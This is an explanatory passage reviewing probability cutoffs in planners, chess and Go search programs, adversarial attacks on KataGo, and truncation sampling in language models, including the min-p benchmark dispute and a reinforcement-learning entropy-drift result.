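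A planner can also learn which outcome to keep for each action, for instance by testing the alternatives on small practice problems. If it assumes that every drive ends in a flat tire, it finds the short route impossible and correctly takes the long one. Assuming the worst outcome would not work in Blocksworld, because a planner that expected every block to slip could never build a tower. Yoon and colleagues point out that for any fixed rule about which outcome to keep, it is easy to design a domain where the rule does badly. The reliability of a learned choice therefore depends on how representative the practice problems are.

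Another repair is to plan for a few of the ignored outcomes. The planner might allow for one departure from the most likely outcomes during the trip and assume that everything goes normally after that. Allowing for one flat exposes the danger of the short route, so the planner chooses the long one. The extra computation is modest, because the planner only has to track whether the exception has happened yet. But if the car carried one spare and the villages on the long route had none, the planner would give that route a 100% chance of success, although a second flat would strand the car on 18% of trips.

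These methods reduce the harm from ignored outcomes but mostly don't bound it. In *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, Schmalz notes that current replanners cannot guarantee that their solutions reach the goal, and proposes CoGNeRe, a replanner that uses operations research techniques to provide guarantees.

### How later competitions changed the ranking

*An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018* (Geißer, Speck and Keller, 2019) reports that organizers responded to the dominance of determinization by choosing more probabilistically interesting problems. The planner PROST won in 2011 and 2014, and a descendant, PROST-DD, won in 2018. Both build a search tree by sampling possible futures, so they take improbable outcomes into account.

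These planners still use determinization to make rough first estimates. PROST gives each new branch of its search tree a starting value from a model that includes only the most likely outcomes. Two versions of PROST-DD competed with explicit cutoffs. One dropped outcomes with a probability below 50% from this estimating model, and the other dropped those below 10%. A flat tyre with a probability of 20% would be missing from the first version's model but present in the second's. With either version, the main search could still sample the flat tyre and correct the estimate, given enough time.

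The 2018 problems included a rare test against an opponent. In Wildlife Preserve, the planner sends rangers to protect parts of a reserve from simulated poachers, who remember where the rangers went for a set number of steps and attack where they expect to find none. A good planner lures them into areas where rangers are waiting. Geißer and colleagues report that policies based on determinization are informative when the poachers' memory is short, but their quality drops quickly as the memory gets longer. The poachers respond only to the rangers' habits, not to the planner's cutoff, but that is enough to make the simplified model a poor guide.

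No planner dominated every domain in 2018, and only about five points separated the top three. Geißer and colleagues consider the scoring flawed when the best possible result on a problem is unknown.

The 2023 competition moved to problems with continuous quantities, such as controlling drones, reservoirs and heating. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, report that 29 competitors registered for the probabilistic track, four teams qualified and only one made a working final submission. The winner, DiSProD, carries whole probability distributions forward from one time step to the next and adjusts its actions to improve the predicted result. It had the best result on 18 of the 40 problems, some of which were ties. The organizers' baseline had the best result on 15 problems, including all five car-racing problems, when it optimized a fixed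 sequence of actions, and on 10 when it optimized a policy that reacts to the state. No determinizing replanner was among the finishers, so these results can't show whether one would still be competitive.

### The organizers' choice of problems

FF-Replan's overall score in 2004 depended on 14 problems in which every mistake was reversible, and its rank fell sharply on the other six. Later organizers chose problems that expose the weaknesses of determinization, so its decline also resulted partly from the selection of problems. Yoon and colleagues had suggested using a replanner to help design future problems, to make sure that it would do badly on them. Taitler and colleagues, writing about the 2023 deterministic track, say that no year's domains represent all possible tasks and that overall scores are necessarily biased.

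A comparison within one domain is more informative, especially where someone has calculated the best possible result, as with the 23% and 57% in Tireworld. Even there, small differences mean little. A planner that succeeds half the time will often score anywhere from 12 to 18 in 30 attempts, so the 7 and 9 successes of two planners in Tireworld don't show which is better.

The competitions also don't show how often real tasks contain avoidable dead ends. A delivery robot can turn round if it enters the wrong corridor, but it probably can't continue after falling down a flight of stairs. Before using a replanner in a particular building, an engineer can at least check for hazards such as stairs.

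## Pruned moves in chess and Go programs

An opponent in a board game can look for the moves that a program ignores and then play them, whereas a flat tyre is equally likely whether or not a planner has allowed for it. Chess and Go programs therefore provide a test of whether someone can exploit a cutoff, and researchers have trained attackers specifically to beat one of these programs.

### Pruning that cannot change the answer

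Minimax is the classic way for a game program to look ahead. The program builds a tree of moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends, and works backwards. It assumes that it will choose the moves with the highest score and that its opponent will choose the replies with the lowest. With thirty legal moves in each position, a program looking six moves ahead (three by each side) has to score 729 million positions.

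Alpha-beta pruning skips much of the search without changing the result. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees a score of 3. It then examines a second move and finds an opponent's reply that limits the score to 1. The second move is worth at most 1 whatever the other replies lead to, so the program can skip them.

Similar reasoning works in games with dice if scores have known limits. Suppose scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and a backgammon program already has a move worth 0.5. Another move leads to six equally likely rolls, and the three that the program has examined score −0.2 each. Even if the other three all scored 1, the average would be only 0.4, so the program can drop the move. It can do this without treating any roll as impossible, because it assumes the best possible score for each roll it hasn't examined. If scores had no upper limit,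 the program would have to examine every roll.

### Pruning on a guess

In *An Analysis of Forward Pruning*, Smith and Nau (1994) distinguish these provable methods from forward pruning, which relies on a judgement that may be wrong. Some versions of forward pruning use a rule of thumb that is usually right instead of an explicit probability.

Null-move pruning relies on the fact that making a move is nearly always better than passing. The program passes for the side to move, then searches the resulting position less deeply than usual. It compares that side's score with β, the score at which the opponent would avoid the original position because another line is at least as good for them. If the score is still at least β, a real move would presumably do as well or better, so the program skips the full search.

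A program that uses late-move reductions sorts moves so that the most promising come first, searches those to full depth, and searches the later ones less deeply. If a later move scores surprisingly well, the program searches it again to full depth. The method therefore fails only when the shallow search misses what makes a later move good, as it may with a sacrifice whose benefit appears many moves later.

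ProbCut has an explicit probability cutoff. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a 1995 paper on it by Michael Buro. The designer runs shallow and deep searches on many sample positions and measures how well the shallow score predicts the deep one. In the simplest case, the deep score equals the shallow score v′ plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The program skips the deep search if

v′ ≥ β + σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

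because the deep score would then reach β with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This is the same formula that set the delivery robot's distance from the wall. In the board game Othello, where the score is a difference in discs, a σ of 4 discs and a δ of 5% would require a shallow score 6.6 discs above β.

The 5% applies to each skipped search, and a program may skip thousands of searches before it chooses a move. The figure also reflects how well the shallow search predicts the deep one in the sample positions, and the prediction may be much worse if an opponent steers the game into unusual positions.

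The open-source chess engine Stockfish combines null-move pruning, late-move reductions and a form of ProbCut with ordinary alpha-beta search.

### When passing would be the best move

In some chess positions, called zugzwang, the player would do better to pass than to make any legal move. These positions violate the assumption behind null-move pruning.

Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on d7, one step from becoming a queen. Black has only a king, on d8, and it is White's turn. White wins by moving the king to e6. Black's only legal move is then to c7, White's king goes to e7, and Black can't stop the pawn. If White's king goes to d6 instead, Black has no legal move but is not in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate.

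A program playing White with null-move pruning might proceed as follows.

1. It examines the king move to d6 and scores it as a draw.
2. It turns to the king move to e6 and, before searching Black's replies, lets Black pass.
3. White has to move again. Moving the king to d6 gives stalemate, and any other king move leaves the pawn undefended, so the best result is a draw.
4. The program concludes that Black has at least a draw after e6. The move can't be better than d6, so the program skips the full search.

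The program now scores the winning move and the stalemating move as equal, and may play either. A deeper search after the pass would not help, because the position is a draw if Black can pass.

A common guard is to switch the test off when the side to move has only a king and pawns, since zugzwang is most frequent in such endings. That would be enough in this position. Another guard, verified null-move pruning, confirms a successful test with a further search using real moves. Here, that search would try Black's only legal reply and find that White's pawn promotes. *Enhanced Forward Pruning* (Cao, 2019), a student review of these methods, reports that the further search reduces the risk of mistaken pruning. Both guards give up some of the time that null-move pruning saves.

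### Why pruning makes programs stronger

Smith and Nau wrote in 1994 that chess programs using forward pruning had performed worse than those without it, which puzzled them because people seem to prune moves all the time. By 2006, forward pruning was common in game programs, according to *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search* (Lim and Lee, 2006).

Pruning is attractive because it allows a deeper search. In Smith and Nau's model, every position has three moves, and the program drops the one that looks worst. A search ten moves deep then generates 3,069 positions instead of 88,572. The pruned search could go fourteen moves deep without generating more positions than the full search.

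Smith and Nau tested whether the extra depth gained by pruning is worth the mistakes it causes. They generated 5,000 random trees of each size for two kinds of artificial game. In one kind, a position's value built up gradually along the path to it, so moves from the same position tended to have similar values, and dropping the wrong one would matter less. In the other, the final positions were won or lost at random. For the same number of positions generated, the pruned search generally chose the right move more often in the gradual games and slightly less often in the random ones.

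They concluded that pruning suits games in which moves from the same position usually have similar values and the program can recognise the exceptions. Their searches did not use alpha-beta, so pruning would save less in a real program.

Lim and Lee (2006) added a method called *RankCut* to the chess program Crafty. It stops examining a sorted list of moves when a better one is unlikely to appear further down. On top of Crafty's existing pruning, RankCut shrank the search tree by about 10% to 40% at depths of 8 to 12 and preserved Crafty's tactical reliability.

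In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, players can return captured pieces to the board, so there are many more legal moves. *Game-Tree Search Algorithm Based on Realization Probability* describes a shogi program that decides how far to follow a line of play by how likely the players are to choose it. With a cutoff probability of 1 in 1,000, for example, the program would stop after 66 moves if each had a 90% probability, but after three if each had a 5% probability. The gain from this method was equivalent to more than doubling the computer's speed.

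### How pruning errors spread

An error deep in the tree often doesn't change the program's choice. For example, if a program wrongly drops one of several good replies, another may give the same score. Lim and Lee prove that a single error at a random position has at most a 1/b chance of changing the score two levels higher, where b is the number of moves per position.

But those two levels also multiply the number of positions by b². If the program makes errors at a constant rate, the number that get through can grow by a factor of up to b for every two levels of depth. With five moves per position, the error rate would have to fall fivefold every two levels to compensate. Lim and Lee recommend pruning more heavily near the start of the search and less near the end. In *Adaptive Null-Move Pruning*, Ernst Heinz reports that his chess program also did better when it pruned less near the end,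 although he had expected the opposite.

The practical benefit of pruning at earlier moves may be small. In simulated games, Lim and Lee gave each pruning scheme 1,000 positions to search and required a correct score at least 75% of the time. Searches that pruned only at the first move reached an average depth of 5.76, compared with 5.67 for those that pruned only at the last.

It matters more whose moves the program drops. A program that drops some of its own moves may miss its best continuation and score a line too low. It may score a line too high if it drops some of its opponent's moves, because the reply that refutes the line may be among them. Since the program chooses the line with the highest score, it favours lines whose refutation it has missed. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, except that here the opponent can play the missing reply.

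Lim and Lee checked this on a million random trees for each setting, with five moves per position. The program hardly ever chose the fourth- or fifth-best move when pruning its own moves, but did so far more often when pruning its opponent's. A small preliminary study in chess also favoured pruning a program's own moves more heavily.

### Search guided by move probabilities

The strongest Go programs don't search every line to a similar depth. Silver (2016) describes how AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, uses two kinds of neural network. A policy network assigns a probability to every legal move, having learned to predict experts' choices. A value network estimates who will win from a given position. The program uses both in Monte Carlo tree search, which extends the tree one visit at a time. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

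Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the visits to move a so far, and P(a) is the policy network's probability for it. N is the number of visits to the position, n(a) is the number that went to move a, and c is a constant. The second term directs visits to moves that have a high probability from the network and few visits so far.

Suppose results run from 0 to 1 and c is 1. Suppose also that the favourite move has a probability of 50%, has received every visit so far, and has an average result 0.1 higher than the starting value of an untried move. An untried move with a probability of 10% then gets its first visit after about 8 visits to the position. One with a probability of 1% gets its first visit after about 190, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 after about a million.

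The formula therefore has no fixed cutoff, since √N keeps growing and every move eventually gets a visit. But any real search ends, and in this example a search of 4,096 visits never tries a move rated below about 1 in 600. With 10 million visits, the cutoff falls to about 1 in 32,000. A single visit may also not be enough, because if the value network wrongly scores the resulting position as poor, the search returns to higher-rated moves.

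In chess, this approach competes with alpha-beta search. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a policy network, won a cup at the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2023.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. It lost the fourth game after Lee placed an unexpected stone on move 78. Google, which owns AlphaGo's developer DeepMind, put the chance of Lee playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

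WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reported that Demis Hassabis, who headed DeepMind, said AlphaGo's mistake came on move 79. Lee had already played move 78, so AlphaGo could no longer leave it out of the search, and pruning that move does not by itself explain the loss. The low probability of move 78 may still have left AlphaGo with little earlier analysis of the position. A program that hardly examined Lee's reply would have overrated the positions leading up to it, which is the more dangerous kind of error in Lim and Lee's analysis.

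A low probability also didn't always exclude a move. AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game, although Google gave the same figure of 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a human would play it.

DeepMind's public explanations were tentative. Aja Huang, who worked on AlphaGo, discussed the mistake in a talk in June 2016. According to notes in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by the user wineandgolover, Huang asked on a slide whether the right answer had been too deep in the tree, and whether the value network was weak because it had trained on too few similar positions. Huang said the latest version answered move 78 correctly. The note-taker understood that this was mostly the result of more training.

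In a podcast summarized by Hsu (2020), David Silver, who led the research, described such mistakes as "holes" in AlphaGo that showed up in roughly one game in five. He said he had expected that it might lose one game to Lee for this reason. In an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver said that the team had collected 100 positions that AlphaGo misjudged. Its successor AlphaZero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, got all 100 right. Silver concluded that a program learning by trial and error would correct its own errors if it trained for long enough.

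### Attacks on KataGo

That conclusion looks too optimistic after tests of KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in a similar way. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights.

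Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It could no longer beat KataGo once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move, and a rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained an attacker against a version of KataGo with that rule. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large group of stones that forms a closed loop. The attacker gradually surrounds this group, and KataGo fails to defend it until it is too late. The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

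A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such loops. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against these networks and tested two further defences. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, the design used in most language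 models. The table shows how often the loop attack won.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on loops | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more loops | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
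| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The results for 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the attack clearly still works against far more search than anyone uses in normal play.

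The defences made attacks harder without preventing them. After nine rounds of training, KataGo still lost to the last attacker in the series, whose training used 26% as much computing power as KataGo's. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve loops, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

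The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for 2026 engines. More training on known loops probably wouldn't fix the problem, because each defended network learned to beat the old attacks and then lost to a new variation. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program, but in their experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them.

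### Pruned moves or misjudged positions

Neither team mainly blames pruning. Wang and colleagues trace the losses to KataGo's network, which misjudges whether the loop is safe. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical lost game and often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the loop. The researchers also compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the loop was closed. A few components in one layer of the network responded very differently to closed and open loops, and training on loop positions changed those components.

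The cause of the misjudgement is less clear. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that a convolutional network learns a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large loops. The transformer's losses are evidence against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn about positions that neither side would create.

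Selective search probably contributed, since more search often corrected the mistake. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. In another position, the capture was only three moves away, yet KataGo chose the wrong move with 1 million visits and needed 2.5 million to find the right one.

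But the hardest cases look more like misjudgement. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games KataGo had lost while searching 1 million visits per move. They gave it 1 billion visits in each position, and it still chose a losing move every time. In the worked example above, a billion visits would be enough to try any move rated higher than about 1 in 320,000. KataGo therefore probably examined the saving moves but scored them too low, although important replies further down the tree may have received very few visits.

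The two explanations are hard to separate because the move probabilities and the position scores come from the same network, trained on the same games. If positions with loops are rare in those games, both are likely to be wrong there. One test could give every legal move an equal probability, leave the position scores unchanged, and check whether KataGo still falls into the trap.

Attackers can also adapt to the amount of search. Wang and colleagues compared two sets of 25 games that KataGo lost. KataGo used 1,600 visits per move against an early version of the attacker in the first set, and 10 million against the final version in the second. Its last chance to save itself came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 in the second, so it had to search further ahead to detect the danger in the second set. The final attacker had trained against opponents that searched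 more, and had probably learned to set traps that took more moves to complete.

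## Experiments on cutting off improbable words in language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, much as AlphaGo's policy network does to every legal move. A token is a word or part of a word, and a vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of them. The model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for each token i, and the softmax formula converts the scores to probabilities:

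pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. Values above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely, and values below 1 make them less likely. The program running the model draws one token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Truncation sampling applies a probability cutoff before each token is drawn. The program sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. A dropped token cannot appear at that step, because only the draw could have produced it, whereas a flat tyre can still happen when a planner ignores the possibility. The drawbacks of truncation are therefore that the model can no longer write some texts and that errors arise when other software relies on the original probabilities.

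### One distribution, seven rules

Roughly a dozen truncation rules are in use, according to *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026). The table shows seven of them applied, at a temperature of 1, to an example in which the model gives one token a probability of 50% and fifty others 1% each. H is the entropy of the distribution, the average of −ln p, and equals 2.65 here.

| Rule and setting | What it keeps | Kept in the example | Probability kept |
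|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | The k most probable tokens | Favourite and 9 others | 59% |
| Top-p (nucleus), p = 0.9 | The fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to p | Favourite and 40 others | 90% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | Tokens with a probability of at least ε | All 51 | 100% |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | Tokens with a probability of at least ε or √ε · e⁻ᴴ, whichever is smaller | All 51 | 100% |
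| Min-p, 0.05 | Tokens at least 5% as probable as the favourite | Favourite only | 50% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | Tokens whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest | Probably the favourite only | 50% |
| Typical, τ = 0.9 | Tokens whose −ln p is closest to H, until they add up to τ | Depends on how it breaks a tie | 90–100% |

The result for top-nσ is uncertain because the standard deviation is calculated from the logits of the whole vocabulary, including thousands of tokens with almost no probability. The 1% tokens have logits 3.9 below the most likely token's, so top-nσ keeps them only if the standard deviation is at least 3.9.

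The tokens that min-p drops each have a probability of only 1%, but together they make up half of the distribution. Top-p limits the total probability it drops. Epsilon judges each token separately, so its result depends on how the probability is divided. If the same half were split among a thousand tokens at 0.05% each, epsilon would drop all of them.

Small changes near these cutoffs can have large effects. Raising min-p from 0.02 to 0.021 reduces the number of tokens kept from 51 to one. Temperature can have a similar effect because the usual implementation applies it before the cutoff. With min-p at 0.05, only the favourite remains at a temperature of 1.30, but at 1.31 all fifty other tokens return and the favourite's probability falls from 100% to 28%. Real distributions rarely contain fifty equally likely tokens, so the change would normally be more gradual.

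Typical sampling can even drop the favourite. In the example, −ln p is 0.69 for the favourite and 4.61 for the others, so all are equally far from H, at a distance of 1.96. With the favourite at 51% and 49 others, the favourite ranks first, and a τ of 0.2 keeps only that token. With the favourite at 49% and 51 others, the others rank first, and the same τ keeps twenty of them and drops the favourite. Khanbayov and Kurban found that typical sampling with a τ of 0.2 dropped the most probable token at 8.8% of recorded steps. Higher values of τ make this less likely, and a τ of 0.9 keeps the favourite in both versions of the example.

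Some newer rules try to remove the dependence on temperature. Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature because temperature rescales all the logits equally. *Min-K Sampling* (2026) criticizes Top-nσ for relying on statistics that the thousands of very unlikely tokens can distort, and instead uses how the scores fall off among the leading candidates.

### How small cuts add up

Without truncation, drawing one token at a time reproduces the model's distribution over whole texts exactly, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Truncation changes this to

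P_cut(text) = P(text) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

if the sampler keeps every token in the text, and to zero otherwise. Zₜ is the share of the probability that the sampler keeps at step t.

If the sampler cuts 5% of the probability at every step, a 100-token sample from the full model has a 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% chance of containing no cut tokens. The truncated model therefore can never produce 99.4% of the 100-token texts that the full model would write. A robot's collision risk compounds over many steps in the same way. Top-p sampling at 0.95 cuts at most 5% per step and often less, so under that rule the chance is at least 0.6%.

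The formula also shows that truncation changes the relative probabilities of the texts it keeps. With top-k at 10, a step like the one in the example multiplies a kept text's probability by 1/0.59, or about 1.7. A step where the ten most likely tokens already have 99.9% of the probability hardly changes it. Kept texts with many uncertain steps therefore gain the most.

Khanbayov and Kurban measured how quickly texts generated with two common cutoff rules, min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95, diverge. They had the small model Qwen3-1.7B solve 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, under each rule, using the same random draws until the rules disagreed about a token. The texts had diverged in 73% of cases after 256 tokens and in 93.5% after 1,024, although the average chance of a disagreement was only about 0.5% per token. But many differently worded solutions lead to the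 same correct number, and in eight comparisons between pairs of rules or settings, accuracy never differed by more than about 2.4 percentage points.

### Why dropping unlikely tokens can help

The usual reason for truncation is that a model's probabilities are least reliable for tokens it rates as unlikely. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, credits this point to Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced top-p, and to Hewitt and colleagues, who introduced epsilon and eta sampling. Finlayson and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, trace some of the errors to the model's last layer. That layer calculates tens of thousands of probabilities from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't set each one independently.

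The risk of an error also grows with the length of the text. If a model gives a total probability of 0.1% at each step to tokens that make no sense in the context, a text of 1,000 tokens sampled from it has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. The model then predicts the rest of the text partly from that token, so one mistake can lead to others.

La Rosa tested when truncation improves answers, using thirteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, including two released in 2026. The models answered 50 questions from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, three times at each setting. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10. Those six gave no more wrong answers than at 0.7, but many more of their responses reached the length limit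 or never stated an answer.

Truncation reversed most of this damage. La Rosa tested truncation rules on four fragile models at a temperature of 1.3, and every rule improved accuracy. The best rule for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. But on six models that had kept their accuracy, no rule clearly improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, roughly the range of the usual default settings. The largest gain measured was 3.3 points, though the true gain could be as large as 9.

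These results fit the idea that truncation protects against errors in the tail, since a high temperature gives the tail more probability. Models also broke down at lower temperatures on MMLU-Pro, where their answers were about twice as long, as one would expect if errors accumulate. But La Rosa turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason for thousands of tokens before answering.

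### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p as a way to keep text coherent at high temperatures. The threshold rises and falls with the probability of the most likely token, so min-p keeps few tokens when one continuation dominates and more when many are plausible. In the example, the 1% tokens would pass if the most likely token had a probability of 20% or less.

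Their main benchmark tests used Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Rule | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | Min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 |
| GPQA | Top-p | 29.0 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 |
| GPQA | Min-p | 29.2 | 25.9 | 28.1 | 26.3 |

Min-p has a large advantage at high temperatures, but it still does much worse on GSM8K at those temperatures than either rule does at 0.7. GPQA has four-option, graduate-level science questions, so guessing would score 25%. Min-p therefore mostly kept the model producing valid answers at a temperature of 2, and those answers were hardly better than guesses.

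Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity, on a scale from 1 to 10. Of the 70 respondents, 54 passed attention checks. The researchers concluded that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p, and the programme committee of ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, selected their paper for an oral presentation.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined each part of this evidence. In a blog post of the same name, Schaeffer says the work began with a doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to think that all the rules were roughly equal and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

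In its analysis of the human study, the original paper left out a third of the scores, those for plain sampling without truncation, and combined all the settings in a single test. One setting was top-p at 0.1, which keeps only the most probable word whenever its probability is at least 10%, and raters gave those stories very low scores for diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues excluded that setting and ran twelve tests, comparing min-p with plain sampling and with top-p on both ratings at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests. In written comments, more raters preferred plain sampling than min-p.

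Schaeffer and colleagues then ran a much larger test on the GSM8K benchmark, with models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule. Because of the optimizer's curse, a rule tested with more settings tends to get a higher best score, so they compared the best scores from equal numbers of settings. In this comparison, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other rules. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the format of the questions, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with another format, and min-p did better on 2 of 12 models. The two tests took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors.

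In a third part of the evidence, another language model judged creative writing, and min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain sampling. The original paper also reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.0% rather than 50.1%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.1% rather than 50.4%). Its claim that more than 54,000 software repositories used min-p was based on a text search with many false matches.

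Nguyen and colleagues revised their paper in response, adding the missing ratings, withdrawing the count of repositories and running a second human study, which they say "reinforced our findings". Schaeffer and colleagues disagree, because min-p led in that study only under conditions where it scored lower than elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues also defend comparing rules at a fixed temperature, arguing that users often choose the temperature first. They cite independent tests in which min-p did well, including one where creative writing scored 62 with min-p at a temperature of 1.5, compared with 51.5 for a baseline at 1.0.

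The two sides are partly answering different questions. The evidence supports min-p over top-p if a user has already chosen a temperature of 2, but Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case if the user can choose any temperature. La Rosa's results on newer models are consistent with that case. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, but note that performance there is meaningfully worse overall.

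Most benchmarks are also too small to detect small differences. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that detecting a one-point difference between two rules, with one answer per question, takes about 15,000 to 24,000 questions, far more than any of their four benchmarks contains. Using the same random draws for both rules reduces this number. Eight answers per question would then be enough on GSM8K, while AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, would need about 210.

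### Words that the model can no longer choose

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used five open models to calculate the probability of each token in human-written fiction, news reports and encyclopedia articles. Top-k truncation at 10 would have excluded 18% of those tokens, top-k at 50 and top-p at 0.9 about 8% each, and top-p at 0.95 about 4%.

In a separate analysis with three sizes of GPT-2, an older model, top-k at 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". Function words are often easy to predict, while a writer may have dozens of good choices for a noun.

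At least for these models, the tail can't consist mainly of mistakes. Top-p at 0.9 dropped 8% of the probability on average and 8.8% of the tokens that people had used. If the tail were mainly mistakes, people would have used the dropped tokens much less often than the model predicted. The model may still divide the tail's probability badly among individual tokens, and Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that an average match doesn't show that the model's probabilities are accurate.

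If a cutoff excluded 4% of the tokens in human text, each independently of the others, a model could generate only about 2% of human passages of 100 tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn against this calculation because exclusions may cluster in the same passages, which would leave more passages with none.

The type of rule matters as well as its strictness. An epsilon threshold of 0.0003 excluded 4.2% of tokens in human-written text and kept about 91 candidates on average, while top-p at 0.9 excluded 8.8% and kept about 86. Epsilon keeps more candidates when many words are plausible, as in the worked example, and fewer when the model is confident. The study didn't rate the quality of text written with epsilon, so it shows an advantage only in the range of words available.

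### Training on truncated samples

Truncation can do more damage when a model learns from its own samples. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program scores them. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the tokens in answers that scored below it. Some systems sample the answers from a truncated distribution but update the full one.

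Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, work out the consequence. Suppose the algorithm adds the same reward c to every token it samples. The logit of token i then changes on average by

η · c · (μᵢ − πᵢ)

where η is the step size, πᵢ is the token's full probability and μᵢ is its probability after truncation. Without truncation the two are equal and the change averages zero. With truncation, μᵢ is zero for every dropped token, so a negative c raises the logits of all of them. In the worked example with top-k at 10, this happens to 41 tokens. The sampler never draws them, so no failed answer counts against them directly.

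Such a negative c can arise even though the scores within a group average zero. Long answers fail more often, and many algorithms give every token equal weight, so the penalties on long answers outweigh the rewards on short ones. The model gradually moves probability to the tokens that the sampler cuts off, and its output becomes more random.

In one test, Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.95, counting answers that ran too long as failures. Its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 training steps and to zero after 50. When they corrected the mismatch, the model reached 69.2% after 100 steps.

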